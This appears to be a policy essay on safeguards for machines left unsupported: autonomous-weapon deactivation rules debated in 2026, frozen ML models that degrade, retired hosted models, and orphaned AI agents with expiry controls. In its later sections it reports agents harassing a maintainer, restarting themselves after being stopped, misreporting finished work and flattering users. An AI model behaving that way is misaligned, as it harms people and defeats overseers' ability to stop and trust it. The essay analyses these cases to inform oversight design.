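Jamming is also one of the main reasons to build autonomous weapons, since a drone that needs no operator can go on attacking after it loses contact. A stop command is therefore least likely to reach the weapons that have the greatest military value under jamming.

China's delegate described one alternative in the debate of 1 September 2026, saying that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when disconnected (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Such a weapon would deactivate even if the army that deployed it were no longer there to shut it down. But an enemy could also disable it by jamming its connection, so an army that expects jamming will not want it.

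| Safeguard | During jamming | After the army has gone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio command | May not arrive | Nobody sends it | Needs a sender and a link |
| Stopping when contact is lost | Stops the weapon | Stops the weapon | An enemy can trigger it |
| Timer | Still works | Still works | The clock can fail |
| Battery the weapon needs to fire | Still runs down | Runs down unless recharged | No exact date |

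A timer that starts when contact is lost, like the one on Voyager, would be a reasonable compromise. A loitering munition could continue through an hour of jamming and still become harmless the same day. A sentry gun might get three days, so an enemy would have to jam it continuously for that long to switch it off, which is far harder than jamming it for a minute. A battery could serve as a backup if the clock failed.

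It is less obvious what the timer should do in an autonomous weapon than in a mine. A mine explodes where soldiers put it, but a drone may have come down on a roof or in a school playground, where self-destruction could kill the people the timer was meant to protect. Self-neutralisation would be safer there. Deactivating a defensive weapon can also lead to deaths. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system that has seconds to respond to incoming threats. People in a town under attack would want such a system to keep working if it lost contact with its operators, but years later, unsupervised, it could shoot at an airliner.

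The clause can also be read more strictly. One could argue that a weapon cannot "be deactivated in a timely manner" if jamming prevents anybody from deactivating it. On this reading, a radio receiver alone would not be enough where jamming is likely. The clause doesn't say whether deactivation must be possible only at launch or for as long as the weapon is active.

Ireland tried to settle a similar question in another paragraph by proposing that humans must be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland noted that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway, which supported the proposal with changes, replied that humans need this ability only when the law requires a new judgement. Norway's answer works well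 for a missile in its last seconds, but an abandoned weapon is a harder problem because nobody is left to make the judgement.

### What changed in 2026

The draft went through several versions in 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a new rolling text of 5 June, a draft report of 7 July, further suggestions from the chair, and a revised draft of 3 September. The group adopted the report by consensus at a final session that began on the evening of 4 September.

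| Subject | December 2025 | Early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration and area | Limits, without figures | Limits, without figures |
| Number of attacks | Limited | Deleted in the chair's suggestions; several countries wanted it back |
| Perimeter and military objects | Separate measure | No longer a separate measure |
| Changes to mission parameters | No "significant" change without a human | No "material" change without a human |
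| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |

The change to the deactivation clause matters most for abandoned weapons. On 1 September, delegates described the clause as requiring that the weapons can be "deactivated or neutralized in a timely manner". The list of built-in mechanisms had apparently been removed. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also summarises the measure as an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. On 3 September, the chair outlined the main changes and mentioned none to this clause, according to another United Nations transcript.

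The December draft listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation as options. The September wording would still allow such mechanisms but no longer suggests them to designers. "Neutralized" is vague because it could mean that a fuze disables itself or that a soldier shoots the drone down. The ICRC noted that the clause requires only that users be able to deactivate the weapon, not that they do so.

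The rule on mission parameters became slightly clearer but kept its main weakness. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reported that some observers had worried in January about the word "significantly". The chair chose "material" in September because he found terms like "significantly" ambiguous, though engineers may still disagree about which changes are material. By then the text allowed a change if a human made or authorised it. Belgium objected that this could be any human, even an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted it to be somebody operating the weapon. After both the army and the manufacturer have gone, either version helps only by forbidding the change.

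The chair also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that a country could not use lawfully. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Brazil, Chile and several others regretted the removal. The paragraph could have been useful for ageing weapons because it covered manufacture, when makers could still add a timer.

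### How the draft compares with the mine rule

The draft on autonomous weapons sets no deadline for deactivation, no maximum failure rate and no requirement for a backup, unlike the mine protocol's rule for scattered anti-personnel mines. A country could satisfy the draft with a mechanism that works half the time, unless its lawyers read a reliability standard into the general rules on control.

The two sets of rules overlap. A scattered mine that detects people with a seismic sensor is still a mine, so countries in the protocol must meet the protocol's limits however sophisticated the mine's footstep classifier is. The draft matters more for drones and sentry guns, which the mine limits were not written to cover.

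On 1 September the United States proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. It objected to "in a timely manner" because, it said, the law of war sets no abstract time limits on weapons. The proposed wording comes from the mine protocol's rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, the weaker of its two rules for scattered mines. Even that rule calls for a built-in mechanism and a backup, where feasible, and the American proposal included neither.

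One advantage of the proposal over "timely" is that it names the event that should trigger deactivation. A commander can usually tell when a minefield or a sentry gun has served its purpose, but a machine can't easily detect this, so without a commander the rule needs a substitute such as a date. China suggested that designers include deactivation and self-destruct capabilities "as needed", which would rightly place the duty at the design stage but let each country decide whether it applied.

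The mine limits should not be copied exactly, because thirty days would be far too long for a drone that flies for an hour and probably too short for an air defence system with a permanent crew. A rule could instead require the maker to declare how long a mission lasts and make the weapon harmless within a fixed multiple of that time. Testers could then measure a failure rate, as they do for mines. No proposal in the 1 September debate went this far, and China objected that even the existing references to duration and geographical scope were too limiting.

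### Whether existing law is enough

Russia, the United States and Israel hold that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, or see little need for new binding rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each country should choose its own methods of human control. Israel said the draft's measures were practical tools for particular situations, not requirements. Türkiye joined the consensus but opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

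The United States said that an attack always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. It also said that deactivating a weapon, or intervening while it operates, is sometimes not feasible. That is true of a missile about to hit its target, but it is a weak reason to leave a timer out of a sentry gun, since mines have had timers for decades.

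General rules already require commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers and take precautions in attack, and Norway noted that the duty of constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change. But these duties fall on people, and an abandoned weapon has nobody to carry them out. Mines are the best evidence that general duties are not enough. The duty to protect civilians already applied to mines, but governments still found in 1996 that they needed deadlines and limits on failure rates. Ukraine told the group that part of the list of measures had parallels in the Hague agreements of 1907. It probably meant deactivation, since the rules on drifting sea mines are an obvious parallel.

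The ICRC wants a binding treaty that also bans autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk unlawfully attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban would also remove the weapons most likely to harm people returning home after a war, though a gun that fires only at vehicles could still fire on a tractor by mistake. Human Rights Watch supports the ban but urged governments to adopt the draft anyway and leave improvements to the negotiations.

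Support for negotiations has grown. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries, three of them observers, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026 more than 70 countries were ready, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate that most members want.

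### The Review Conference of November 2026

Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the 128 member countries from starting treaty negotiations at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

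The conference instead told the experts to draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

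Both assessments are fair. The experts' new mandate is to write the instrument itself, rather than formulate elements of one as before, so they have a chance to restore built-in mechanisms and add a deadline. However, Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Opponents also have little reason to compromise while the text's legal force is undecided.

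Even a binding protocol could take years to apply to existing weapons. If the experts finish in 2028 and a new protocol allows the same nine-year delay as the mine protocol, a sentry gun built in 2027 without a timer could lawfully remain in use until at least 2037.

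## Machine-learning models left unchanged while the world changes

A sentry gun built in 2027 and still in use in 2037 would probably identify vehicles with a model trained on pictures taken before 2027. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and unless somebody changes them, the same picture will produce the same output in 2037, even though vehicles, uniforms and roads have changed.

### Three ways the data can change

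A robot might drive through a wheat field, photograph each plant and spray herbicide on those its model classifies as weeds. Such a robot could encounter all three kinds of distribution shift that Holzinger and Colletti (2026) describe in *Drift Happens*.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as when a weed missing from the training pictures spreads into the field. In label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, as when weeds multiply after a wet spring. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Oilseed rape growing among wheat is a weed, but if the farmer switches to growing rape, the same plant is the crop and the robot destroys it. With *x* for the picture and *y* for the correct label, the three shifts are changes in P(*x*), P(*y*) and P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the picture.

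Label shift can do a lot of damage even if the plants look the same as before. Suppose the model recognises 95% of weeds and mistakes 2% of wheat plants for weeds. If 100 of 1,000 plants are weeds, the robot sprays 95 weeds and 18 wheat plants, so 16% of the plants it sprays are wheat. If only 10 are weeds, it sprays about 10 weeds and 20 wheat plants, so two thirds of the plants it sprays are wheat.

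### How models have aged in tests

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure ageing broadly. They tested each of four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date. Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations, though that figure does not measure how much worse they got. Some hardly changed for several years, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

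A fixed model's average error can change only if something about the data changes, so Vela and colleagues went too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data cannot fully explain. They had chosen datasets in which the outcome showed no abrupt changes, but the change may be in how the inputs relate to the outcome, which a chart of the outcome doesn't show. They were still right to warn that a smooth chart is not evidence that an old model still works.

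Some of the longest tests of unchanged models come from hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on records of operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models on 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three became less accurate, and their estimated risks matched the actual risks less well. The readmission model's performance changed most. Readmissions had fallen from 9.3% of cases to 7.3%, so a model that had learned the old rate would tend to overstate the risk. The gap in accuracy between male and female patients also widened in all three models, which an overall average would not show.

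A model can stay good at ranking cases while its probabilities become badly wrong. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of forecasts at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. When each child arrived, their model estimated the chance of admission, and the sum of these chances predicted how many beds the hospital would need that day. Without retraining, the average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, mostly because the model predicted too few admissions. Yet in 2024 it still gave a child who was admitted a higher chance than one who was sent home 80% of the time, down from 85% in 2019.

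This ranking measure, called AUROC, also stayed high in Hong Kong. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on patients from 2008 scored 0.852 on patients from 2018, against 0.878 for a model trained on patients from 2017. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, found that its model still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths in the last part of the period. Analysts can correct this "level drift", as the study calls it, by re-estimating the baseline risk. A hospital can do so because it knows which patients died, but a machine that never receives outcome data can't. The drift would affect a robot with a fixed spraying threshold, because the robot depends on the predicted values and not just their ranking.

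Some training methods produce models whose performance declines more slowly, but these models can be less accurate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares several methods on hospital records over eight years. One lost 18% of its performance in the hospital system where it was trained and 25% in another. A second lost less than 2% in the other system, but its worst-case performance was the lowest of all the methods even when new. The second may still be the better choice for a machine that nobody will update, because a designer can plan around a weakness that stays the same.

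### How far the evidence falls short of decades

The longest of these clinical tests cover ten years, a third of a 30-year deployment. Holzinger and Colletti covered a much longer period by training image models to tell male from female students in 37,921 portraits from American high schools, taken between 1905 and 2013. Of the models trained on portraits up to 1944, the one that did best on later portraits was 98.4% accurate on those from 1944 but averaged 82.9% for the years after. But most of the models trained on portraits up to 1978 did better on later portraits than on those from 1978, perhaps because 1970s fashions made the task unusually hard. The number of years since training is therefore a poor guide to how well a model works.

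They also found that the models that were most accurate when new lost the most accuracy, and they recommend giving weight to durability when choosing a model. Their convolutional networks, a type of model suited to images, lost up to 13.9 percentage points on data from future years, while a small, simple network lost 7.1. But the convolutional networks averaged up to 79% accuracy on those years, compared with 62% for the simple network. Guessing would give about 50%, so the simple network had little accuracy above chance to lose.

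Telling two groups apart in standardised portraits is also much easier than driving through a field. These studies replayed old records, whereas a working robot changes its surroundings. Any weed that the model mistakes for wheat survives and sets seed, so over the years the field could fill with the weeds that the model most often mistakes for wheat.

### A threshold that stops working

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, so a designer can program the robot to leave a plant alone when the confidence is too low. To set the threshold, developers run the model on plants whose correct labels they know. They then choose the lowest threshold for which no more than 1% of the answers above it are wrong.

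Suppose the new robot classifies 8,000 of every 10,000 plants this way and makes 80 mistakes. Years later, the farmer starts sowing clover between the rows to protect the soil. The training data contained no clover, and the model confidently classifies much of the clover as weeds.

| | Plants | Above the threshold | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When new | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 1.0% |
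| Later: familiar plants | 9,000 | 7,200 | 72 | 1.0% |
| Later: clover | 1,000 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Later: all plants | 10,000 | 7,800 | 612 | 7.8% |

The error rate is now almost eight times what the designers intended. But the robot now leaves 22% of plants alone instead of 20%, a change too small to attract attention. A higher threshold would help only if the model were less confident about clover than about familiar weeds, and nothing in its training ensured that.

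### Detecting unfamiliar plants

The robot could also check whether a plant looks like anything in the training data. The developers convert each training picture into a list of numbers, usually taken from the inner layers of the model. The robot does the same for each new picture, measures the distance to the nearest training list, and leaves the plant alone if that distance is above a limit. The developers might set the limit so that the robot wrongly leaves 1% of familiar plants alone.

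This check would catch the clover if it looks different enough from every familiar plant. It would also reject wheat on unusually dark soil, which is a nuisance but doesn't harm the crop. It can't detect concept drift, because oilseed rape looks the same whether it is a weed or the crop. It also can't detect that familiar weeds have become more common, because each picture still looks familiar.

Comparing many inputs at once can reveal slower changes. Williams and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the hospital's patients of 2022 to 2024 from those of the first year. Its AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 showed that the patients' data had clearly changed, and the comparison did not require knowing which patients the hospital had admitted. But a change in the inputs doesn't always make a model worse. Vela and colleagues found models whose errors stayed almost constant while their data drifted.

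### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier. For the robot, the steps could be:

1. Collect 999 plants that the model has not trained on and label them correctly.
2. Give each plant a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly on that plant.
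3. Sort the scores and note the 990th smallest, *q*.
4. For a new plant, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label with a score of *q* or less.
5. Spray only if "weed" is the one label left.

If the new plant comes from the same source as the 999 plants, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of being no higher than *q*, in which case the set contains the correct label. The robot sprays a wheat plant only if the set lacks "wheat", so this mistake affects at most 1% of all plants on average. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces more sets with both labels, so the robot sprays less.

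The guarantee holds only on average, so errors could be far more common in one shady corner of the field. It also limits mistakes as a share of all plants, so the share among sprayed plants can be higher. Most importantly, it holds only if new plants come from the same source as the 999, and the clover does not. Statisticians have extended the method to changing data, but the extensions need either information about how the inputs have changed or a continuing supply of correct labels.

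### Why the monitor ages too

An unsupported robot would ideally stop when its accuracy fell too low, but it generally can't estimate its accuracy from unlabelled pictures. Imagine two fields that look identical, in which 30% of the plants are oilseed rape and the model classifies all the rape as weeds. This is correct in the first field, where the farmer is growing wheat, but wrong in the second, where the farmer is growing wheat and rape together. The pictures, the model's answers and its confidence levels are the same in both fields, but its accuracy differs by 30 percentage points. Any monitor that uses only this information must give the same estimate for both fields, so the estimate will be off by at least 15 points in at least one of them.

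The problem can become solvable if the designer makes an assumption about the shift, such as that only the proportion of weeds, *w*, changes. The model from the earlier example flags 95% of weeds and 2% of wheat, so the share of plants it flags is 0.95*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*). If the robot flags 11.3% of plants, *w* must be 10%. If it flags 2.9%, *w* is about 1%, and the robot can calculate that most of the plants it sprays are now wheat.

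The same calculation fails when clover arrives. If clover raises the flagged share to 17%, the formula gives 16% weeds, and the robot would estimate that a larger share of its spraying was correct than before. The designer chose the assumption when the robot was new, so the monitor can become outdated, like the model.

People notice many of these failures today. Davis and colleagues mention a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whose alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. The model was then temporarily out of use. Hospitals also learn within days whether a patient was admitted or died. A sprayer that returns a week later can detect that a plant is dead, but not whether killing it was a mistake.

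### Falling back to a simple rule

A simple rule can outperform an old model. In the first year of the Perth data, the hospital admitted about 36 children a day. A constant forecast of 36 would have been wrong by roughly six beds a day in 2024, judging by the averages and spread that Williams and colleagues report. The unchanged model was wrong by 10.6 beds a day. The model was clearly better than this rule when new, so at some point in between, the hospital would have done better to switch to the rule.

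Without recent outcomes, it is hard to know when to switch to the fallback. One solution is to set a time limit on the model's use, for example three years, unless someone tests it on freshly labelled data and renews it. This limit would sometimes retire a model that still worked, but it doesn't depend on the model or its monitor detecting the problem. The fallback also has to suit the machine. A sprayer can close its valves, whereas a self-driving car needs working perception even to reach a minimal risk condition.

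### Letting the machine keep learning

The alternative to freezing a model is to let it keep learning, which worked well in Perth. With weekly retraining, the forecast error fell from about 2.5 beds a day in 2019 to 1.8 in 2024, and monthly retraining was nearly as good. Each round took about five minutes on four powerful graphics processors. But the hospital's records supplied the correct answer for every child, independently of the model's predictions.

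A robot without such records would have to learn from its own answers. The 540 clover plants it misclassified would count as examples of weeds, and its next version would probably be even more confident about the mistake. Someone could also deliberately give it misleading training examples.

Even updates based on real outcomes can have side effects. Davis and colleagues adjusted the readmission model six times over the ten years, using a drift detector to decide when. This restored its overall accuracy, but the model then identified a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted than it had when new. Updates to the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close a gap that had opened between the two groups. An analyst can see such effects and decide whether to accept them, but a machine that updates itself unattended would keep running without that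 review.

For an unsupported machine that can hurt someone, freezing the model is usually safer than letting it keep learning. Its errors may grow as the world changes, but it remains the model that was originally tested. Continued learning makes sense if the machine automatically receives correct outcomes to learn from and fixed limits outside the model restrict what it can do. A cautious compromise would let a weed-spraying robot learn to leave more kinds of plants alone, but never to spray new kinds.

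### Language models and the date

Agents built on large language models carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Most of a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. An agent can look up newer facts while its search tool works, but the model may not treat them as real.

Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports on a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Without internet access, Google's model disputed that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, but it accepted the date once it could go online. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, quotes reasoning in which the model took real news for satire, a simulation or a test even when it had search results. These are one user's examples, and the model's final answers were nearly always reasonable. Still, an agent that treats real events as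 a test could take risks it would otherwise avoid. These models were also only a year or two past their training cutoffs, while a system left unsupported for decades could be thirty years past its own.

Software can put the current date into a model's instructions, but this may not change everything the model has learned about time. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 2021 there", varying the year, and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense. Across 13 models, the year at which the tense changed was on average within ten months of the training cutoff. Telling a model that it was a different year changed the year it gave when asked in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7%. The models were mostly small and openly available, and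 the researchers tested grammar, not an agent's decisions, so it is unclear how much the mismatch would matter in practice.

Asking a model how old its knowledge is doesn't help much. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), models may state a cutoff that is too early while making up events from well after their training. Several also appear to have more than one partial cutoff, so their knowledge can be current on one subject and outdated on another.

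### Hosted models that disappear

Many agents don't contain a model at all, but send requests to one on a developer's servers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI show how briefly these models remain available:

| Model | Version dated | Shutdown | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
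| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (scheduled) | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, although it announced the retirement of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Both companies send these warnings by email, which is no use if the agent's owner is no longer there to read them.

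Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied models sold through the online marketplace OpenRouter and found that developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months. By then the version earns little, because customers have moved to newer models. At that rate, somebody would have to move an agent to a new model about 22 times in 30 years. Anthropic has committed to preserving its old models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but an agent's designers can't count on that.

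After a model is shut down, requests to it fail. Whether the agent then fails safely depends on the software around the model. If an agent has opened a greenhouse's water valve and its next request fails, the valve may stay open. The software needs a rule that closes the valve when no valid answer arrives.

An agent can also keep running on a model that nobody has tested it with. Some providers offer a general name that always points to a recent version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in 19 months. A general name avoids a sudden stop, but the agent's behaviour may change without anyone checking it. Requesting a specific version is safer for an agent that could do harm unattended, because the agent stops getting answers when that version is retired. The retirement date can depend on the host. Amazon's cloud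 service listed Claude Haiku 3 for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it on its own platform. A model that runs on the owner's computer has no retirement date, and its developer cannot recall it.

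## AI software that runs with no operator

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, which are the numbers that make it work. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer of a hosted model can monitor its use, limit requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue it. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

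*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, states more generally that developers who publish or leak a model's weights will "in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build with them.

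### When somebody finds a flaw later

Suppose researchers discover in 2031 that certain wording in an email makes a 2026 model forward its user's private files. If the model is hosted, its developer can block the wording or replace the model for everyone that day. If it is open-weight, the developer can publish a warning and a corrected version, but every existing copy keeps the flaw until somebody replaces it. A company that adapted the model with its own training data would have to repeat that training on the corrected version and test the result. A copy on a machine that nobody maintains will keep the flaw for as long as it runs.

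The flaw may also be in many products at once, because many developers build on the same few models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can make all of them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem because it publishes open-weight models itself.

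Websites that distribute models can remove a flawed one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Tse and colleagues consider the main remaining points of control to be these websites and the companies that run downloaded models for customers. But removal only prevents new downloads from that site, and people may upload adapted copies without the original restrictions on use. Removal could also hinder repairs, since a volunteer fixing an old robot may need the exact model it uses.

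Developers therefore have to do most of the safety work before release. They can offer a model to selected testers first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and publish the weights only after safety evaluations. They can also remove dangerous material from the training data. This resembles a passive mechanism, because nobody has to maintain a safeguard against knowledge the model never acquired. However, the model can still use dangerous information it finds through a search tool. Add-on filters are much weaker, because anyone with the weights can switch them off.

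Users of some machines benefit when nobody can recall the model. A Moxie robot with its own copy of a model, for example, could have kept talking after its maker shut down. Open weights also let outsiders find and repair flaws after the developer has closed. The case for publishing a model's weights is therefore strongest for machines that can do little harm and whose users would suffer if the machines stopped working.

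### Agents that outlast their owners

An agent with access to email or a payment account can keep working after the person who set it up has left. *Taming Orphaned AI Agents* (BugBounty_Leo, 2026), an anonymous and unverified forum post, describes an automated code review program that was still running six months after its developer had left the company, and still had permission to change the company's main code.

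Data from a security company suggest that neglected agents are common. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by Arrakis Security of thousands of its customers' agents. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Some may run only every three months, so the 180-day figure is the better sign of neglect. Arrakis sells protection against the risks from such agents, and its customers may not be typical.

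An idle agent can still do harm. Anyone outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending a message to the right web address, because those agents did not check who had sent it. Like the AMSAT-OSCAR 7 satellite, they could become active again after a long silence, and they would still have their old access to company systems.

In a well-documented case from February 2026, an AI agent had an operator but was close to abandoned. The agent, MJ Rathbun, offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him or her. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the maintainer's account in the AI Incident Database, quotes the anonymous operator as saying that they gave the agent replies of five to ten words and left it to manage its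 own scheduled tasks.

The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. They had used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The maintainer could only ask the operator to shut it down, and could not do so until the operator came forward. If the operator had died or lost interest, it might have taken much longer to stop the agent. It is uncertain how independently the agent acted. The maintainer estimated a 75% chance that it wrote the post without instructions and a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack.

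### What keeps an agent running

Imagine that an employee of a small chain of shops sets up an agent to check the stock every morning and order more goods. The employee then leaves, and nobody else knows about the agent. It needs five things to continue, and the company can arrange for each of them to lapse:

| What the agent needs | Why it may last for years | How it can lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | A card pays for a rented machine automatically | The rental ends unless somebody extends it |
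| Credentials | The agent's keys never expire | Each key works for one day |
| Money | The agent can charge a company account | It has a prepaid balance with an end date |
| Network access | The agent's connections stay open | Permission to reach each outside service expires |
| Scheduled tasks | A task repeats without an end date | The scheduler gives every task an end date |

Scheduled tasks are easy to create and forget. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own rented machines, which ran day and night. By default, the software woke each agent every 30 minutes to look for work. When a researcher asked one agent to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no condition for stopping and reported that it had finished. *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) points out that when an employee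 leaves, a manager may take over their tasks, but that an agent has no manager or teammates to take over the tasks it creates.

The experiment also suggests that many abandoned agents would do very little. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks often failed until a software update fixed them partway through the study, and an unsupported agent would not have received that update. Newer agents may need less help, so these findings are a weak reason to rely on abandoned agents to stop by themselves.

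A prepaid budget works best against an agent that spends too much. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which an agent keeps calling a model or a tool because nothing limits the repetition. The paper also presents a program that finds such loops, which was tested on 6,549 collections of agent code. An agent stuck in such a loop soon uses up its prepaid budget and stops.

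An agent that does little can run for years on the same budget. In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), which would cost 30 cents at an assumed price of $5 per million. At that rate, a prepaid balance of $60 would have covered the model's costs for almost five years, so a budget also needs an end date.

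Credentials have a similar weakness. If the shops' agent needs a new key every morning, it can lose access within a day. But if another program issues the keys automatically without checking that anyone is still responsible for the agent, the agent can keep getting them for 30 years. In the Arrakis data, 19% of agents had keys in their settings that never expired, so they didn't need new ones.

The missing check could be a lease that a named person must renew, perhaps every three months. The program would issue keys only while the lease was valid. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts and credentials that software uses, recommends that each agent have a named owner, a condition for retiring it and a regular review. If the owner leaves and the company closes their account, nobody can renew the lease by mistake. The company could appoint a deputy so that the agent doesn't stop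 when the owner is on holiday.

Renewing an agent's lease should require more than answering an email, because an agent that manages its owner's mailbox could answer it. A physical security key would be harder for the agent to use. A manager responsible for 40 agents may still renew all their leases without looking, in which case the renewals would show that somebody was there but not that the agents were safe.

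*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes contained tests in which some agents, without being asked, arranged to restart after somebody stopped them. An expiry control should therefore be outside the system's reach. An end date in the agent's instructions would not be enough, because the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit their instructions, and some had full control of their machines. The controls are better placed with the bank, the supplier and the company that rents out the machine, because each can refuse a request whatever the agent does.

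The access should lapse in stages. The shops' agent could first lose permission to place orders, then a few weeks later lose permission to read stock levels and warn staff that something is running out. A sudden stop could leave the shops with empty shelves before anyone noticed that the agent had been doing the ordering.

### Licences inside the chip

These controls work well for an agent that rents its computer, but if the agent and an open-weight model run on a machine that somebody owns, there is no rental for a provider to end. Several researchers have proposed building a lease into AI chips, mainly to enforce export controls and limit large training projects. The same mechanism could stop abandoned software.

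*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a design that works roughly like this:

1. A regulator writes a licence that states how much computing one chip may do. It signs the licence with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use an old licence again.
3. The chip stores the number, starts work and counts how much computing it does.
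4. When the chip reaches its allowance, it stops until it receives a new licence.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that needs a valid licence to run normally. Somebody can bring the licence on a physical device, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Without a valid licence, the chip may either shut down or run more slowly. Slowing down would be less disruptive for users who depend on the chip, but an abandoned agent might need so little computing power that it would carry on as before.

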